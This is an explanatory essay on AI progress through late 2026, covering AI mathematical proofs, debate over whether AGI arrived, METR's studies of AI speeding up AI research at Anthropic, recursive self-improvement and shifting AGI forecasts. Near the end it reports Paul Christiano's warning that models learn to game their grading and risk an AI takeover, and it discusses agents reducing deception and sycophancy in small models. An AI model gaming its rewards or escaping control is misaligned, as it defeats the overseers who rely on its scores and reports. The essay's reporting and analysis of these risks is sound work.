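In a smaller project, the physicist Nathaniel Craig wanted to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points. He supplied the strategy and Astra did most of the detailed proof, some of it in Lean so that a computer could check that part. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

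People disagree about how far the mathematical results generalise. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as when AI overtook humans at arguably their most difficult mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of AI, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. Williams thinks the ability may extend little beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

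Yudkowsky and Williams could both be right. A wedding's success depends on the tastes of two families, and nobody can run it a thousand times to see which plan works best. Results from 2026 support Yudkowsky on tasks that can be tested quickly and with certainty. There is less evidence on other tasks, but Epoch AI's finding in November that no model met its standard for an employee supports Williams.

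### Did AGI arrive in September?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" and told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's Jensen Huang then said that AGI had arrived. News reports differed on whether OpenAI shared Brockman's view. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered Astra the likely start of AGI, and quoted the definition of AGI in the company's charter. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was speaking for himself.

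Several researchers disagreed. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to how much the models consume. He argued that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, answered Huang with a list of ten varied tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They would count success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

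Goertzel's remark was about Astra, and it would be harder to defend if applied to the systems behind the year's best-known proofs. The AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The Riemann proof and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm came from Claude models. A claim that one system is generally intelligent has to rest on that system's own results, and Astra does have some. For example, mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped to lower that bound to 186.

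Astra's release changed little under most of the AGI definitions that compete with OpenAI's. Agüera y Arcas would date AGI years earlier. Astra can keep notes on a long programming task and search its earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as workarounds, and Legg's minimal standard requires an AI to learn a job as most people can. A better bound on the gaps between primes falls far short of the kind of discovery Hassabis asks for.

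Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, make it doubtful that Astra was the first model to do so. They don't refute Brockman's claim, because neither test is a representative sample of the economy and OpenAI's table gives no human scores for comparison. No one can check his claim until he names the work he has in mind and shows how well people do it.

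## 2025 and 2026: AI speeding up AI research

By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its own software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), and the company said its research was going significantly faster as a result. The size of the speedup is hard to establish, and a randomised trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

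### A trial that found a slowdown

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers from major open-source projects. Each picked tasks from their own to-do list and split the big ones into pieces of an hour or two, for a total of 246 tasks. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still thought it had, by about 20%.

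METR began a second trial in August 2025, with better tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that with AI, tasks now took the returning programmers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but warned that it didn't trust these numbers.

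The trial ran into trouble because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the rest. AI saves 25% of the total time, but if the programmer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 14%.

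METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Programmers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, couldn't say how long a task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that participants can't choose, and assigning each person to work either always or never with AI. This last design would make recruitment even harder.

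### Why faster coding isn't equally faster research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Most benchmarks of AI research test coding, which is only part of this work and falls mostly under designing experiments.

Suppose AI does 80% of a project's work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the other 20%. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which also limits teams of agents. Making the AI another ten times faster would cut the project only to 20.8 hours, because 20 of the 28 hours are work that AI doesn't speed up.

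The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

### Eight times as much code

A much larger number came from Anthropic itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this implies for research. Kwa (2026) uses a standard formula from economics for output that needs two inputs:

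research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. The people Kwa asked typically guessed about half. If code output rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, research output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa means this as if every researcher worked 2.8 times as fast, which is worth more than having 2.8 times as many researchers.

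The formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking or talking to colleagues. Kwa varied that assumption and found that it hardly mattered:

| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
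| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people write it only as they need it, so an eightfold rise in code output means that coding has become extremely fast and has freed a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, people move most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour can produce the same rise. The estimates agree so closely partly by luck, since they would differ more if code output had risen much less or much more than about sevenfold.

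The project in the 3.6-fold example needed a fixed amount of code for each hour of other work. If research worked that way and coding had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers now work quite differently or that much of the new code has little value.

Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI access wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. People at METR also now generate code they would not have written by hand, such as a web page for watching long agent runs, or a complete second version of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Writing code with AI is also fun, so people may do more of it than is useful. Kwa still thinks a speed-up below 2 is unlikely and gives a central estimate of about 2.5, though others at METR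 disagree.

Even moderate effects of the kind the critics describe would lower the estimate, though. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, and half of the code left after correcting for that is worthless, useful code has risen about 2.2-fold and Kwa's formula gives a speed-up of 1.5 instead of 2.8. But the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also speeds up the other half of the work by a factor of 1.3, the original estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time, one of the measures that Chan and colleagues want companies to track.

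Research also depends on chips for experiments, so even a precise figure for how much AI speeds up researchers wouldn't give the speed-up of research as a whole. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast speed up research by a factor of 1.8, and they would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double its pace. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. It added that the gains were mostly in engineering, with less in research judgment.

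### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic let METR study the question inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there, until 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

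On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which includes unreleased Anthropic models.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
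| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

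METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The main estimate then implies that AI added about 0.7 to an old pace of 1, and other causes added 0.2. The 1.4-fold estimate implies that AI added only about 0.3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

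The reasons behind the 80% are secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders therefore have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust. That is easier because METR is independent and some of its people had expected a smaller number. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

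### Did Anthropic only catch up?

The best objection to METR's reading uses public data. In November 2026, the forum user nostalgebraist looked separately at each company's scores on Epoch AI's index (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). The acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate until late 2025, when they did so by about the same amount and then rose in a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's had. If AI assistance had doubled the speed of a field already moving twice as fast, the best models should now be improving at four times the original pace, and they aren't. So Anthropic may simply have got large-scale reinforcement learning to work a year after OpenAI.

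This would also explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer. OpenAI's faster progress was already part of the earlier period, so the change was smaller.

METR attributed most of the current pace to AI even after seeing Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, which is some evidence for that view. But it accepted that other causes had mattered in the initial acceleration of late 2025. A one-time improvement in training methods could start a faster trend, which AI assistance could then sustain. A reader who has only the public evidence can't distinguish this from nostalgebraist's explanation. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at released models could even see a single jump, at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

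### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Researchers can raise effective compute only by making methods more efficient. Suppose efficiency used to rise tenfold a year and physical compute threefold, so effective compute rose 30-fold. At twice that pace, effective compute would rise 900-fold a year. If physical compute still only triples, efficiency has to rise 300-fold, which is about 2.5 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times.

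Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows as the square root of labour when the chips stay the same, so 2.5 times the output takes about six times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times from their internal models.

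Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. It agrees with what the staff reported, but that isn't strong support, because the programmers in METR's first trial thought they were 20% faster when they were 19% slower. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, researchers would need to work only about 2.5 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa had estimated the same 2.5-fold speedup in July from the amount of code.

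### Anthropic's own threshold

These differences matter to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

Anthropic's risk reports in February and August 2026 both rated the risk from automated research as low. In May, after reviewing the February report, METR said it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of employees, and METR thought the survey had too few people, coarse questions and a framing that made the answers hard to interpret. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had stopped being informative because its models scored close to the maximum on them, according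 to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The public version of the August report stated that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2".

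METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as meaning that Anthropic had already met it. Expectations count under the policy as well as observations, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before anyone settles whether the true figure for October was 1.4 or 2.

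### Doing research and judging it

Two studies from August 2026 fit Anthropic's remark that the gains were in engineering more than judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers, trying to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

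For each fault, the agents had a measurement that showed whether a method worked. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested models on a task without one. A model had to read two proposals for safety research and pick the one that experts considered better. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Over the 92 pairs tested, random choices would agree 50% of the time, give or take about 5 points, so even the best model was only slightly better than guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

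Other evidence on judgment is more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which an AI system predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts could. A benchmark result is a fact that a model can learn to predict from thousands of past examples, whereas the quality of a safety proposal is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts don't always agree. So models may already be good at judging ideas that a quick experiment can test, but much worse at judging which questions deserve an experiment.

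Good judgment about which ideas to test matters more as the rest of research gets faster. If agents can produce a thousand reasonable proposals a day but a company only has the chips to test ten of them at full scale, writing proposals faster hardly helps, and nearly all the value lies in picking the right ten. People still do most of that picking. A model that did it well would take over the 20% of the work that limits the speed-up in the earlier example to 3.6-fold.

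### Could the process feed itself?

Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says its models can't do this yet and that it isn't inevitable. If it happened, better AI would do more research, which would produce better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast research effort grows compared with the difficulty of finding new ideas.

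Economists describe the contest with one number, *r*. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^*r*

Imagine that AI does all the research and that the number of chips never changes. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. If *r* is exactly 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last one, the AI works twice as fast, and the doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the formula gives:

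| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 18 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 2 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | about 13 months |

If the value is above 1, progress accelerates even without more chips, which people call a software intelligence explosion. The formula can't hold forever, because no method can make a computation infinitely efficient, but even ten doublings of efficiency would be an enormous change.

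Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and his co-author Tom Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6 in 2025, with a middle value of about 1.2. That range includes every row of the table. It is wide because researchers have to estimate *r* from past progress, when the number of chips was also growing. If cumulative research effort had doubled once a year while efficiency rose 2.8 times a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, efficiency would have doubled about 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, making *r* about 1.5. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain to inventions that save more compute at larger scale, and only 9% a year to changes that work equally well at any scale. If the number of chips were fixed, only the second kind would count, and *r* would be about 0.1.

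### Do experiments need more chips?

That second calculation is one version of the main objection to a software intelligence explosion. A million researchers sharing a fixed number of chips can think of more experiments than those chips can run. In Greenblatt's formula, research effort rises only as labour^0.55 when compute is fixed, so *r* would have to be above 1.8 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate.

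One reply is that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a company can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips, and the threshold for *r* moves back toward 1. This is true of experiments on small models, but not of ideas that researchers can test only in the largest runs the chips allow, because those runs use all the chips for just as long however good the methods are. Alex Paino's experience of changes that failed at GPT-4.5's scale suggests that such ideas are common.

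METR's assessment provides some new evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, goes through the loop in three stages:

1. Better models supply more research labour. Anthropic's models improved by about two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, and the labour they supplied appears to have grown a great deal. Davidson now thinks that this stage is much stronger than he used to.
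2. More labour adds to total research effort. Progress roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. It doesn't test the more moderate view that chips would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson raises his estimate only slightly.
3. More research effort produces better models. Some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from causes other than AI labour, so a given effort may have achieved more than people expected. He raises this one a little too.

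Doubt about one stage of the argument strengthens another. If AI labour did not cause the acceleration, and Anthropic did not hire much faster or give its researchers many more chips for experiments, the remaining explanation is that research effort produces more progress than people thought. Nostalgebraist's account is of this kind, because it in effect attributes the acceleration to one very productive method that Anthropic adopted late. But a company can adopt such a method only once, so the gain from it is little evidence of how productive the next year's research will be.

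Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way", and he is less convinced than the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. METR found no bottleneck, but its finding covers only the next twelve months, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Nobody has yet run the most informative experiment, which would be to give a team better AI assistants but the same chips and see how long the extra progress lasts.

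A value of *r* below 1 wouldn't make progress slow, either. Replacing human researchers with faster and more numerous AI ones would give a large initial boost, even if it later faded. In reality, the number of chips also keeps growing.

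## 2020 to December 2026: forecasts of when human-level AI arrives

In 2020, the most detailed public forecast gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. In November 2026, a group of forecasters said AI would probably be able to take over AI research the following year. Between the two, most forecast dates moved earlier, though not steadily, and some moved because people changed what they were forecasting. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that all five moved their estimates earlier in recent years, but none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

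### Counting operations

Ajeya Cotra made the 2020 forecast in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how many operations training a transformative model would take and when somebody could afford them. "Transformative" meant changing the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The range of estimates came from biology. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in thirty years. Evolution took perhaps 10⁴¹ operations, counting the nervous systems of all the animals that led up to people. Cotra gave most weight to figures in between, based on the computation needed to train a network about as powerful as a brain. The forecast depends mostly on which figure is right, and that is still unresolved. GPT-6 Astra's training run used almost a thousand times the lowest figure and about a hundred-trillionth of the highest.

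Cotra also assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated that the compute required for language models halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because deep learning had kept improving with scale and partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed enough to count as transformative.

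### Asking researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast for a 50% chance of this was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

Other respondents in 2023 were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their median answer was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but the wording made a difference of 69 years, compared with 13 for the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The gap suggests that many researchers who build AI systems lack the considered view of the date that these surveys assume they have.

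They also underestimated how soon AI would solve major mathematical problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the December 2024 survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, and Claude helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

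In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. This result doesn't give a date for AGI, and it depends on what counts as a current approach. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model six months earlier. A respondent who considered the training used for reasoning models new could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within a few years.

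A Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI in spring 2026. The panel uses a stricter definition than most. According to Lee's summary in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), AGI must outdo the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

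Todd compared such forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

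Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects better than its benchmark results. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The panel's 2050 date is for AI that can do most office work at an affordable price, so its members' poor record on benchmarks is a reason to expect an earlier date but doesn't show how much earlier.

### A scenario with a year in its title

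*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and soon afterwards becomes superintelligent. Its central assumption, set out in the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, is that better software can improve AI enormously within months or years, without much more training compute. If that is wrong, automating programming would still be useful, but the rest of the scenario would take much longer.

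The team's single most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their medians were later. Suppose, for example, that the chance of AGI is 5% before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2029. Many readers took 2027 as the date the team expected. Eli Lifland, one of the team, said on AXRP's *50* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

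Forecasters then moved their dates later. Some had thought that greatly expanded reinforcement learning might produce a leap in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had considered a time horizon of eight hours possible by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. There was no leap, although progress was faster than before, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

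Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out. Around the start of 2026, the team published a new model, and Lifland's median for a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, was early 2032. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The new model gave later dates mainly because the team assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the programming.

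Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. METR's revised task suite had shown faster growth, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued at that pace. Kokotajlo now assumed that the horizon doubled every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is a judgment about what a horizon means, and it removes 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or more than six months at his new rate.

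### Extending the time-horizon trend

Anyone can make a simple version of this forecast. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

That takes about 12 months if the doubling time is 105 days, or about 24 months if it is the older figure of seven months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds almost two and a half doublings, if success falls off with task length as it did for GPT-5.

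| Tasks that take a person one month | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 80% success | end of 2027 | autumn 2029 |

The faster rate has fit the data so far. It implies a 40-hour horizon by late August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon METR estimated at about a work week, came out on 3 September. The slower rate implies reaching 40 hours in January 2027. But the two measurements come from different task suites, and the 16-hour figure was only a lower limit.

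A month in the table is a month of work for a skilled newcomer. Judging by METR's comparison of contractors with its own staff, an experienced employee might do the same task in one to four days. The tasks also have clear tests of success, while a month of office work includes unclear requests, colleagues who change their minds, and lessons from the first week that matter in the fourth. Models still retain such lessons mostly as notes. The calculation therefore gives a date for month-long programming tasks with automatic tests, and a forecast of AGI needs a further argument that AI will also become able to do other kinds of work.

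The extrapolation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. AI that speeds up research would shorten it, while a shortage of chips or money would lengthen it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo had come to share some of these doubts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. They switched to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumed that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20:

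log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The target is easier to justify than a time horizon, but the starting point is uncertain. Starting from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff had reported in April would give September 2027, while starting from Kokotajlo's rough lower limit of 1.04, taken from METR's trials, would give spring 2030.

### November 2026

METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

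All the forecasters on the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI that is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

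The forecasters used several methods. Simple extrapolations, for example of how many research tasks Anthropic has automated, mostly gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. The forecasters also ran their existing model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date from those runs was February 2027.

The February date is the weakest of these results because the model behind it assigned less than a 4% chance to what then happened. The model may be wrong, and keeping only the few runs that match what happened doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. The simpler methods don't depend on the model's structure, but several rely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

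In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job the way a person does. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

By late 2026, forecasters disagreed mainly about whether AI needs another breakthrough, whether faster research will speed up further research, whether the supply of chips and money will keep growing, and what counts as human level.

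### Whether AI needs another breakthrough

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever all think that today's models lack something basic, either an understanding of the physical world or the ability to learn as people do. Sutskever said in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. According to Voss, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had delayed AGI by 5 to 10 years. Language models have since mastered most of those puzzles, which weakens Chollet's case. It weakens Sutskever's less, because no model yet gains skill from a year in a job as an employee does.

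Demis Hassabis also sees gaps but expects developers to close them soon. In January 2025 he said AGI was three to five years away, which meant between 2028 and the start of 2030. In October 2026, Kanchwala reported that Hassabis expected it within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, and was "updating nearer and nearer". His range has narrowed but hasn't moved much.

AGI can look further away when forecasters list the remaining gaps than when they answer a single question about when it will arrive. Suppose AGI needs five advances and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2029. The chance of getting all five is 33% if they are independent, and 80% if they always arrive or fail together. They probably aren't independent, because one method has often filled several gaps so far. Reinforcement learning, for example, improved both reasoning and planning. AI that helps with research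 should also help with every item on the list.

### Whether faster research compounds

In November, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, warned in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He argued that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. A takeover needs AI that is both very capable and badly controlled, so his warning implies that very capable AI could come soon, though it isn't a forecast of AGI. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks a takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months at the current pace.

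Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt what others inferred from them (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR measured the automation of AI research, and its report contains no evidence about the step from there to AI that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from medicine, law or management that AI companies can't produce in-house.

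Tadepalli also doubts that AI explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. If compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast even without further help from AI.

He then tests a claim that AI makes researchers seven times as fast, using Greenblatt's formula for how labour and compute set the pace of research. Seven times the labour makes research 2.9 times as fast, and a 91% cut in compute would cancel that gain. So a company that believed the claim should be willing to lose up to 91% of its experimental compute rather than give up AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and their median answer was 30%, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3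 times. However, the researchers were comparing current models with GPT-5.2, so the figure leaves out any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

These points make the seven-fold figure hard to believe, but they don't explain the faster progress. Davidson had already pointed out that if AI labour didn't cause it, then either hiring or growth in experimental compute also sped up, or research is more productive than people thought. Tadepalli's strongest point is therefore the one about experimental compute, which Anthropic could settle by publishing its compute figures.

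### Whether inputs keep growing

Even people who doubt that research compounds can expect AGI soon if spending keeps rising as it has. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year will have a hundred times as much in about 3.3 years. At 1.5-fold a year, which may be all that investors can support once spending reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, the same increase takes more than 11 years.
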